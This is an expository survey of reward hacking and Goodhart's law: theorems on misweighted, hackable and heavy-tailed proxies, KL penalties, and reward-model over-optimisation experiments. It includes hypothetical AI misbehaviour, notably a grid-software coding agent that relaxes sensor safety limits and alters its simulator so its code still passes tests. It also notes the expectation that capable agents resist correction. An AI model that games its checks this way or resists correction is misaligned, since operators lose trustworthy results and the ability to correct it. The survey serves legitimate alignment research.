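A proxy can include every feature people care about and still give those features the wrong weights. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with every such feature but may trade them off at the wrong rates. Maximising such a proxy always leads to the frontier, the set of states where no feature can rise unless another falls, but some of these states may be terrible. Cross and colleagues prove that when the features can vary only within limits, every state on the frontier is the best one according to some proxy of this kind. So if people value at least one frontier state at or below a given level, maximising some proxy that includes every feature will drive true value down to that level or lower.

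They describe a restaurant run by an AI agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and has accurate figures for both. If it weighs the two wrongly, it could buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible.

This theorem establishes that bad proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues stress that it does not show how likely training is to produce one. In Neth's example, a proxy that adds up weighted features would push beauty to 0 only if it weighted happiness at least 19 times as heavily as beauty. A proxy that gave happiness twice its proper weight would end at about (3.74, 2.74), where true value is 6.47, only 0.17 below the best. In this small world, a moderate error in the weights does much less harm than leaving beauty out.

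Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that in complex environments, a designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information to make any fixed, outcome-based proxy safe for a sufficiently capable agent.

### Proxies that never point the wrong way

A designer could look for a proxy that stays reliable throughout optimisation, instead of asking where the optimiser ends up. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) made this idea precise for reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule for choosing an agent's action in each situation, possibly at random with set probabilities. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that switching from one policy to the other raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists,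 they are unhackable. If one reward function ranks two policies as equal and the other does not, that does not count as ranking them in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room has a true value of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much. A proxy can also be hackable because it ignores differences in value between rooms. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (2.5) above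 the kitchen alone.

Even the safe proxies fail once the robot can act at random. One such proxy rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom, while each room is truly worth 1. A robot that cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else has an expected proxy reward and an expected true reward of 0.6. A robot that cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen has a lower expected proxy reward, 0.5, but a higher expected true reward, 1.5.

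Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many situations and actions. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which can choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or they rank all policies in the same order. The paper's abstract mentions only the first exception. A constant reward never misleads the agent because it gives it nothing to pursue, and a reward that ranks policies in the same order as the true one is effectively the true reward.

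The proof represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, with later occasions usually counting for less. The policy's value is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation. Each reward function therefore has a direction in which value rises fastest, unless it gives every policy the same value. If two reward functions have different directions, some small step raises value under one and lowers it under the other, and an agent that can adjust all its probabilities slightly can take that step.

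### Restricting the policies

The result still holds if we consider only good policies, on the grounds that a competent optimiser would not end up with a bad one. Skalse and colleagues prove it for the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best, however small that distance, and for the set of policies that are almost, but not completely, deterministic. Both sets leave room for small steps in every direction, which is all the proof requires. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by a more general method that also covers agents whose predictions about the world are wrong.

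Skalse and colleagues prove, however, that an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward does exist when the agent has only a finite list of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment. Their proof gradually changes the true reward into its opposite. With a finite list, the first change in the ranking must be a tie between two policies. Stopping there gives a proxy that ties two policies the true reward ranks differently but doesn't reverse the order of any pair.

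The theorem fails in some cases, which are easy to exclude, so it needed a small correction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that if all the policies lie on a single line in the space of frequencies, any reward ranks them in order along the line, in reverse order, or all equal, so no useful partial tie exists.

Even so, the finite case is of limited use to designers, because the proof constructs the safe proxy from the true reward, which they usually lack. There can also be very little room for simplification. An environment with two situations and two actions has four deterministic policies, which can be ranked without ties in 24 ways. Skalse and colleagues found that reward functions can produce 12 of these rankings, and that in each of the 12, exactly one pair of policies can be tied without making all four equal.

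Hackability is also a much weaker property than harm. The attic-only proxy is hackable, but a robot that starts out idle and learns to clean the attic makes the house cleaner. If its battery lasted for only two rooms and it had been cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, switching to the attic alone would do harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model assumes this kind of scarcity and predicts where the optimiser will end up. Skalse and colleagues don't assume scarcity, and conclude only that some switch between possible policies would be harmful.

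Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict", and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it "clearly too restrictive". The definition treats a trivial reversal the same as a disastrous one, and it counts reversals that no optimiser would come across. For example, it makes a dishwashing robot's reward hackable partly because the robot could, in principle, solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty. They suggest counting only reversals that reduce true reward by more than a set amount, or weighting each reversal by how likely the optimiser is to encounter it.

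## Theorems about how wrong a proxy is and how hard it is pushed

Whether a proxy's mistakes do serious damage depends on how large they can get and which options they favour. Several theorems study this by writing

proxy score M = true value G + error X

and following the average of G as an optimiser accepts only options with higher and higher M. The threshold rises without limit because the mathematics assumes it, so these theorems are about what happens to true value under extreme pressure. They leave open whether any real system would push that far.

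### Normal errors and heavy tails

With independent normal errors, as in the regressional case, the true value G makes up a fixed share of any score on average. That share is Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(X)), where X is the error, so it is half when the variances are equal. A noisier proxy therefore helps less, but more selection always helps.

This result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential curve as x grows. One heavy-tailed error has the density 2/(π(1 + x²)²). Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1, the same as for a standard normal curve, but when x is large, the error is only about eight times less likely to exceed 2x than to exceed x. The table gives the average true value of options with a given score when true value is standard normal and the error is either normal or heavy-tailed.

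| Proxy score | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 0.04 |

A score of 10 could come from a true value of 5 and an error of 5, or from a true value of 0 and an error of 10. With normal errors, the even split is about 70 billion times as likely. With the heavy-tailed error, the true value of 0 is about 18,000 times as likely as the even split, so a very high score is mostly evidence of a very large error.

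Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for a broad class of distributions. If the error is independent of true value and has a reasonably regular heavy tail that is sufficiently heavier than true value's, the average true value of the accepted options falls back to the average of all options. If the error's tail is instead lighter than every exponential, again in a regular way, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options grows without limit.

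The "catastrophe" in the title is that people end up where they would have been without any optimisation, which is milder than the word suggests. *when is goodhart catastrophic*, an Alignment Forum post on the same theorems, explains the name by analogy with catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network trained on a new task completely forgets an old one but does not become much worse than random at it.

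Exponential tails lie on the boundary between errors for which more selection helps and errors for which it harms. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, consider true values spread evenly between 0 and 1 with an independent exponential error. If the average error is 0.1 and the threshold for the proxy score is above 1, an option with true value g passes with a probability proportional to e^(10g), however high the threshold is. The average true value of the accepted options therefore stays at about 0.90, so raising the threshold further neither helps nor harms.

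A heavy-tailed error is also harmless if true value has an even heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that in this case, when both follow power laws, the correlation between proxy and true value among the top scorers approaches 1. The highest scores then come mostly from options whose true value is exceptional.

### Absent, benign, weak and strong

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort these outcomes into four forms. They examine whether the proxy still correlates with true value among the accepted options as the threshold rises, and where the average true value ends up.

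| Form | Correlation among accepted options | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Approaches its minimum |

The maximum or minimum may be infinite. Independent normal errors produce the benign form. If true value and error both have variance 1, the correlation among options that score above m is about 1.41/m, or 0.014 when m is 100. Those options have nearly identical scores, so the small differences in score are weak evidence of differences in true value. Their average true value is still about 50, but someone who looked only at the correlation would conclude that the proxy had stopped working.

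El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier defined some of the same terms differently. They call Goodhart's law weak when the correlation among top scorers is close to zero, strong when it is negative, and infinite when average true value falls without limit. The two sets of definitions differ when true value is bounded and the error is independent and follows a power law. In that case, average true value rises, then drops sharply and returns to the average of all options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this strong because the correlation turns negative, but it is weak under the later definitions because true value does not end at its minimum.

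For that case they also estimate how selective it is safe to be. If the overall correlation between proxy and true value is ρ, accepting a smaller fraction than about √(1/ρ² − 1) may do more harm than good. At a correlation of 0.99, that limit is the top 14%. Safely choosing the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

### When selection leaves things worse than before

If a proxy's error is independent of the true value G, selecting on the proxy may bring no benefit, but the accepted options can't be worse on average than options chosen at random. An option passes the threshold m if its error is at least m − G, so a better option needs a smaller error. Better options therefore pass at least as often as worse ones, whatever the error's distribution. The accepted options can be worse than average only if large positive errors are more common among options with low true value.

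If true value and error are jointly normal with covariance c, the share of a high score that is true value becomes

(Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(X) + 2c).

This is negative only if c is below −Var(G), which means that each extra unit of true value lowers the expected error by more than one unit. The proxy would then be negatively correlated with true value before any selection, and a designer could discover this from ordinary data. It can't happen when true value varies more than the error, which is the case that Majka and El-Mhamdi study.

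With other distributions, there is no such warning. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true value is standard normal and the proxy is exactly right except for options worth between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. Very high scores then come almost entirely from these mediocre options, because a large error there is much more likely than an equally large true value elsewhere. As the threshold on the proxy rises, average true value tends to 1, because the best of these options need the smallest errors to pass. Kwa and colleagues say it tends to 0, but either way it stops improving.

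Moving the band makes this case harmful. Suppose the noisy options are those worth between −3 and −2. They make up 2% of all options, and the proxy's correlation with true value is 0.96. But nearly all options that score above 6 come from the band, and they are worth about −2.2 on average. The errors have no heavy tail and average zero at every level of true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi state in their abstract that dependence between goal and error does not change the outcome when both are light-tailed, but they prove this only for the jointly normal case.

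El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the harm can be unlimited. In their construction, the error again has mean 0 at every level of true value, and now the same variance too. Only its tail differs, becoming slightly heavier as options get worse. Average true value then falls towards minus infinity as the threshold rises, and can do so even if the proxy's overall correlation with true value is 0.99.

But heavier tails don't always do more harm. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, true value is never negative and averages 1, and large errors occur mainly when true value is close to zero. Options that score above 100 are worth about 0.0001 on average if the chance of an error above x is 1/x², but only about 0.000001 if it is 1/x³, which is a lighter tail. The lighter tail makes large errors rarer, but the options that have them are worth even less.

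This kind of dependence can arise when a system changes the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender whose users come to prefer what it has already shown them. The test used to choose between versions of the recommender underestimates this effect. Across 100,000 versions, test scores and true scores correlate at 0.8. But the version with the best test score, 61,099, has a true score of only 986, while the best true score is 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this suggestive rather than compelling evidence that the law applies in practice.

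### Why staying close to the starting point may not help

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. They maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If P(x) is the new probability of output x and Q(x) is the original probability, the KL divergence is the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outputs. The hope is that the reward model is reasonably accurate near the original behaviour, so that a model that stays nearby cannot exploit its errors.

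Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when rewards have a heavy tail. Suppose the original model produces an output with reward above t with probability 1/t³. It produces outputs that score above a million with probability one in a billion billion. A new model could produce them once in a thousand times and otherwise behave exactly as before. Its average reward would rise by about 1,500, but its KL divergence would be only about 0.03. Producing even higher-scoring outputs less often can both raise the average reward and shrink the divergence, so no positive β rules this strategy out.

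Light-tailed rewards prevent this. If rewards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, raising the average reward to 2 requires a KL divergence of at least 0.31. Likewise, if true value is light-tailed, a model that has barely moved from its starting point has nearly the same average true value as before. A heavy-tailed reward can therefore become very large while the user gains almost nothing. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* points out that this result requires true value to be light-tailed, but does not require the error to be independent of it.

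The theorem shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training would find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow, which might still allow true value to improve. They are more worried about developers who cap the divergence or keep adjusting β to hold it near a target. A cap limits how far a light-tailed true value can rise, and once the average reward is large, making rare exploits more extreme may raise it more than improving ordinary answers would.

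They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's rewards for random text looked approximately normal, as did the larger model's rewards for text that a chatbot had written. The larger model's rewards for random text were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text found an example that the larger model scored at 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. But the chatbot was so unlikely to write this example that making it do so 1% of the time would add 13.35 to the KL divergence, while raising the average reward by only about 0.02.

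So these reward models show little sign of the heavy tails that the theorem needs. But the search covered only a tiny part of all possible text, and a light-tailed reward is only indirect evidence of a light-tailed error. Light tails also don't rule out other kinds of failure. Experiments have measured over-optimisation in learned reward models, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on true value.

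Designers can remove a heavy tail by capping the reward, but this may create a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program whose reward is profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so capping the reward would teach the program to ignore the very large gains and losses that matter most.

### How much a designer would have to communicate

These theorems take the proxy's error as given. Marklund and colleagues ask how much a designer would have to tell an agent about the true reward to make the proxy safe. In their model, the true reward gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1, and the designer fixes a proxy reward for outcomes in advance. The agent then learns exactly how the environment turns policies into outcomes and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

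They define catastrophe by comparing an uninformed policy with an uninformed reward function. An uninformed policy contains no information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there. An uninformed reward function contains no such information either, but a highly capable agent optimises it using full knowledge of the environment. The agent might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable because a random formula gave that arrangement a high score.

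Marklund and colleagues assume that the second way is much worse. They set a safety threshold somewhere between the two levels of value and call any average performance below it catastrophic. The threshold can be no higher than the value of the best uninformed policy, so an agent's performance counts as catastrophic only if it is worse than that of a useless but harmless agent. How bad a catastrophe is in ordinary terms depends on how wide the gap between the two levels is and where in it the threshold lies.

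The main theorem uses one more quantity, the attainability of an outcome, which is the probability that a fully informed agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible. Let p be the highest attainability of any outcome, v the safety threshold, and q the average true value from optimising the best uninformed reward plus half its standard deviation. If the agent's expected performance is at least v, the proxy must contain at least

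(1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about the true reward.

A simple case shows why the two factors multiply. Suppose the possible outcomes fall into 1,000 groups, only 1% of outcomes are safe, and the designer doesn't know which group the environment will make attainable. The agent will choose the attainable outcome that ranks highest on the proxy, so it will choose safely at least half the time only if the top-ranked outcome is safe in about half of the groups. This takes about 2.3 bits per group, or 2,300 bits altogether, because the designer has to prepare for every group even though the agent will face only one.

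Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that manages software for an energy grid. Its proxy rewards few outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent relaxes the limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The company could forbid both changes once it knew about them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They suggest that describing one complete outcome might take terabytes, and that a sufficient plan might cover millions or billions of outcomes.

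The formula gives such enormous numbers only with extreme inputs. If v is 0.5, q is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs. Raising the minimum to a terabyte without changing v or p would require q to be about 1 in 2^16,000,000. So safety requires an impractical amount of information only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or individual outcomes are extraordinarily hard to bring about.

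This result also depends on how well the agent can generalise. The main theorem assumes that the true reward of one outcome provides no information about any other, so telling the agent that one blackout is bad doesn't tell it that another would be. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes into cells with equal reward. They argue that the number of bits stays large if all the outcomes in a cell are attainable in the same circumstances. But a broad category such as "the grid stays on and the safety limits stay in place" might be achievable, in one way or another, in nearly every environment. If the proxy could refer to a cell that is attainable 90% of the time, the minimum in the example above would fall from 2.3 million bits to fewer than 3. People would still have to describe the category correctly, but they would not need a separate plan for each possible future.

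The assumption that optimising an uninformed reward leads to near-worthless outcomes is easier to defend for an agent that can reshape the whole world than for one that can only edit a spreadsheet. The theorem also concerns an agent that finds the exact best policy for its proxy, and does not show how close to that a real agent must come before performance drops below the threshold. It further assumes that the designer chooses the objective once and never revises it. Marklund and colleagues suggest that continued feedback could reduce the burden. They leave open what happens with systems that developers train, freeze and then deploy, since these do not explicitly optimise a reward once in use.

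### Just enough capability

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. They start from a mixture of the best uninformed policies and shift probability towards those with a higher proxy reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from that mixture. For any positive number of bits, optimising some proxy with at most that much information improves on the best uninformed policy, if the optimisation pressure is low enough. The result assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value.

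Under very light pressure, the change in average true value is the pressure multiplied by the covariance between proxy reward and true value across the starting policies. If the designer gives the agent even a little information about which of those policies are better, this covariance can be positive, and a small first step then raises average true value. The theorem does not give the size of the improvement or a stopping point, and it guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, not that every proxy has a useful range. It is compatible with Kwa and colleagues' result about KL penalties because, with finitely many outcomes, rewards have a maximum, so there is no unbounded tail for the agent to exploit.

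### Proxies that are wrong almost nowhere

A proxy can be extremely accurate on typical options and still give its highest score to a terrible one. Cross and colleagues prove this for proxies that pass a test of how often they disagree with true value. They call a proxy catastrophic if pursuing it drives average true value to the lowest possible level from any starting point, under any optimisation method that concentrates on the states with the highest proxy scores as its power increases.

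In one of their examples, an agent controls two railway switches. The best of the four settings lets both trains go straight and has a true value of 0.9. Diverting one train is worth 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which train it is, and diverting both makes them collide, which is worth 0. A proxy that values the collision at 1 and the other three settings correctly is wrong about only one setting, but an agent that maximises it will make the trains collide.

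More generally, when values lie between 0 and 1 and no state is perfect, any test that tolerates an error about even one state lets some catastrophic proxy through. If people regard k states as perfect and their values take at least three levels, a catastrophic proxy can pass only if the test tolerates errors about k + 1 states, because the proxy has to overvalue a terrible state and undervalue all k perfect ones, which would otherwise tie with it for first place. In a continuous world where values vary smoothly, catastrophic proxies exist however strict the test is, because a proxy can match true value almost everywhere except for a very narrow spike at the worst state.

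The danger of such a spike depends on how hard the proxy is optimised. Twenty railway switches have 1,048,576 possible settings, so a proxy that is wrong only about the worst one is right about more than 99.9999% of them. An agent that tried 1,000 settings at random and kept the highest-scoring one would choose the worst setting about 0.1% of the time, while an agent that searched every setting would always choose it.

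### Can anyone find the breaking point in advance?

If the outcome depends on what the error looks like among the very highest scores, designers would want to know this before they optimise hard. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that designers of general-purpose AI can't know it, because nobody can write down everything people want from such a system as a formula. The error is the difference between the proxy and this unwritten goal, so its tail is unknown too, and designers cannot tell in advance how much optimisation it will take before true value starts to fall. They call strong Goodhart a "plausible default" and conclude that optimisation needs a limit set on principle.

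People can judge particular outputs without a formula for what they want, but random checks reveal little about rare cases. If reviewers look at 1,000 random outputs and find no serious error, they can be 95% confident that such errors affect fewer than about 0.3% of outputs. An optimiser that picks the best of a million outputs can still find errors thousands of times rarer than that. Ordinary testing is therefore least informative about the kind of outputs a strong optimiser selects, which supports Maier and colleagues' claim.

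However, a developer who cannot predict the breaking point may still be able to notice it. They can increase the pressure in steps, check the outputs that the optimiser selects at each step, and go back if the outputs get worse. This works only if reviewers can recognise worse outputs and the damage is reversible. Maier and colleagues doubt that it would be reversible with highly capable agents, which they expect to resist correction.

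Their claim about the default is less secure. They say that avoiding strong Goodhart requires the error to have a thinner tail than the true goal, which they think is unlikely because the proxy leaves the error free to grow in so many directions. But they use "strong" in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's sense, which includes a decline that ends at the ordinary average. Whether true value falls below that average depends on which options have the large errors, and the noisy band shows that it can do so even with thin tails.

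Maier and colleagues also stress that training never produces a system that perfectly satisfies its objective, because data, computing power and the model's capacity are limited. They treat this as a second source of error, besides the flawed proxy. But it also means that real systems may stop short of the proxy's maximum, whereas most of these theorems apply only at that maximum or on the way to an infinite limit.

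## Experiments with learned reward models

To find out whether true value falls while a proxy score rises, an experimenter has to measure true value at every level of optimisation pressure. Using human judges would be very expensive, because the differences are small and each level needs many judgements. Most researchers therefore use a large reward model instead, and treat its score, called the gold reward, as true value. This gold model compares pairs of answers, and a smaller proxy model learns to predict those comparisons. The researchers then optimise a language model against the proxy and use the gold reward only to measure the results.

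### The curve that rises and falls

Most later work builds on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. They used models from the GPT-3 family, which is now several generations old. The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. In the main comparison, each proxy learned from 90,000 pairs of answers. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote the answers, and they optimised it either by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself.

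With both methods the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold reward over the original language model, d is the square root of the KL divergence from that model, and α and β are positive constants that depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises, and β sets how soon it stops rising.

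The best-of-n curve is a parabola with slope α − 2βd. It peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). A figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the peak's position. The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the peak's distance and four times its KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The formula for the reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the start, where it gives an infinite slope.

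These results are averages over many questions, and the results for single questions are much less regular. For the test question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55.

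### How far n draws can move a model

For best-of-n, researchers usually calculate the KL divergence instead of measuring it. Suppose that no two outputs have the same proxy score and that each is so unlikely that the n draws never repeat one. Rank the outputs by proxy score on a scale from 0 to 1, so that an ordinary draw is equally likely to land anywhere on it. The best of n draws lands at or below u with probability uⁿ, which gives it a density of nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) under that density. This equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and that average is −1/n, so

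KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For 1,000 draws this is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and for 60,000 draws it is 11.00 − 1.00 = 10.00 nats. The corresponding values of d are 2.43 and 3.16, so sixty times as many draws move the model only 30% further.

Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws. They then extended the search to 60,000 draws and found that the formula still held. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data they used to choose it.

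*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the KL formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. If a model has two equally likely outputs and the proxy prefers one, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as the number of draws increases. The formula is close to the true divergence when repeats among the draws are very unlikely, which is usual for long answers but not for one-word ones.

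Because KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n, the gain from best-of-n falls slowly after its peak. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 draws. At 60,000 draws it is still 93% of its highest value, and losing all of it would take about 200 billion draws. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty has no such logarithmic limit on divergence. Each step starts from the model that the last step produced, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

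Reinforcement learning also required far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain and the same subsequent loss. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the pressure different methods apply. When they plotted gold reward against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in gold reward.

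### Why the gold reward fell

Independent normal errors can't explain these curves, because selecting harder on a proxy with such errors always increases true value on average. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal failure, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, making its scores less reliable. In their experiments β fell smoothly as proxies got larger, which they interpreted as a sign that larger proxies remain more reliable on unfamiliar answers. Heavy-tailed errors are another possible explanation, though Kwa and colleagues found little sign of them in the reward models they tested.

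The size of the language model made less difference than one might expect. The 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. With only two sizes tested, this is weak evidence about much larger models.

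### What more comparisons buy

Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Beyond that, more data helped, but only if it was new. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while going over the same comparisons four times made no difference. Gao and colleagues did not find a simple rule for how much a given amount of data helps.

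Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the optimised model may use, then

largest achievable gain ∝ √min(log M, K).

Their theory treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Raising the average of that distribution by Δ takes a KL divergence of at least Δ²/(2σ²), which is achieved by shifting the whole curve without changing its shape. If the KL divergence is limited to K, the average gold reward can therefore rise by at most σ√(2K).

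M limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others. If a fraction p of answers suits a given prompt, the optimiser can at best choose the highest of about 2pM normal draws, which is on average no more than about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the mean. Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to this limit by using the M comparisons to compare every pair among about √(2M) answers and so rank them all. When M is large, the square root halves the logarithm, so the guaranteed gain is within a factor of about 1.4 of the upper limit.

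This theory predicts that gold reward approaches a limit but does not fall as the proxy is optimised harder. The proxy in the construction is the best possible estimate of gold reward given the comparisons, so its average score for the chosen answers equals their average gold reward, and optimising it harder never lowers that average. When gold reward falls in an experiment, the trained proxy must be a worse estimate than the one in the construction.

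To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They collected 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them up, which made 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They varied the number of answers and recorded the highest average gold reward for each proxy.

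That peak closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this rule accounted for 99.2% of the variation between datasets of different sizes, compared with 80.3% for a rule based on √M and 57.1% for one based on M. Across all three proxy sizes, the √log M rule accounted for between 97.0% and 99.2%. This fell to between 94.7% and 96.3% when the two smaller proxies were tested with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's real preference. Results were similar when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the sampled answers that imitates ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The gold rewards were visibly not normal for the four prompts they examined, so the rule seems to hold even when conditions depart somewhat from the theory.

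The evidence for slow, roughly logarithmic growth is much stronger than the evidence for the square root. Plain log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well (99.0%), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The square root fitted clearly better only with the larger proxies and clean labels. The datasets grew by adding prompts, at 300 comparisons each, so the smallest covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. Some of the apparent effect of more comparisons may therefore come from more varied prompts.

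If the rule is right, adding data improves results only slowly. Where data are the limit, the gain is proportional to √log M, so doubling it means raising M, the number of comparisons, to its fourth power. A developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises √log M by only 40%.

The fourth power is a rough guide, because the constants matter. If only one answer in a hundred suits a given prompt, pM is the quantity to raise to the fourth power, and the developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a million. The fitted curves also include a constant term, and a negative one would reduce the data needed for doubling. The rule also doesn't predict when data stop being the limit. With every constant set to 1, the largest search (K of about 8) would have become the limit at around 3,000 comparisons, but the measured peaks kept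 rising up to 300,000.

Still, developers can use the rule to match optimisation pressure to the amount of data. K should grow in step with log M, so a developer who squares the number of comparisons can allow about twice the KL divergence. For best-of-n, where K is about log n − 1, the number of draws can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

Developers can also collect comparisons in rounds, retraining the proxy on the optimised model's latest answers. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that if α and β stay the same and each of k rounds covers an equal share of the distance d, the final gold reward is βd log k higher than a single round would give. Three rounds add 1.10βd, and a fourth adds only another 0.29βd. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later tested such rounds against a gold reward and found a similar pattern. Over-optimisation shrank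 as the proxy improved but never disappeared, and the gains began to level off after three rounds.

### Curves with other shapes

True performance often rises and then falls as an imperfect proxy is optimised, but it does not have to. A proxy that scores every answer exactly 5 points too high still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the answer with the highest score still gives the best one.

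Hadi Khalaf and colleagues study the possible shapes for best-of-n and similar methods in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. One of their examples has a simple solution. The proxy score x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and true value is proportional to x¹²(1 − x), which climbs until x is about 0.92 and then drops steeply to zero. Average true value after n draws is proportional to

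n / ((n + 12)(n + 13)),

and this is largest when n² = 12 × 13, or n ≈ 12.5. If the best possible output is worth 1, a single draw is worth 0.19 on average, and the best of 12 or 13 is worth 0.68. At 156 draws the average is back to 0.19.

The far end of any such curve depends on the very top scorers. If true value is still increasing with proxy score among them, enough draws will eventually help, and if it is decreasing, enough draws will eventually hurt. Khalaf and colleagues argue that true value can change direction at most once as n grows. They state this for any bounded measure of true value, which is too broad. Suppose the bottom half of outputs by proxy score are worth 0, the next 40% are worth 1, the next 9.9% are worth 0, and the top 0.1% are worth 1. Average true value is then

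0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which rises from 0.40 to 0.61 at three draws, sinks to 0.05 at 45 draws and passes 0.99 by 5,000. A single turning point is guaranteed if true value changes direction at most once between the lowest proxy score and the highest. Somebody who sees true value fall can't otherwise be sure that it will keep falling.

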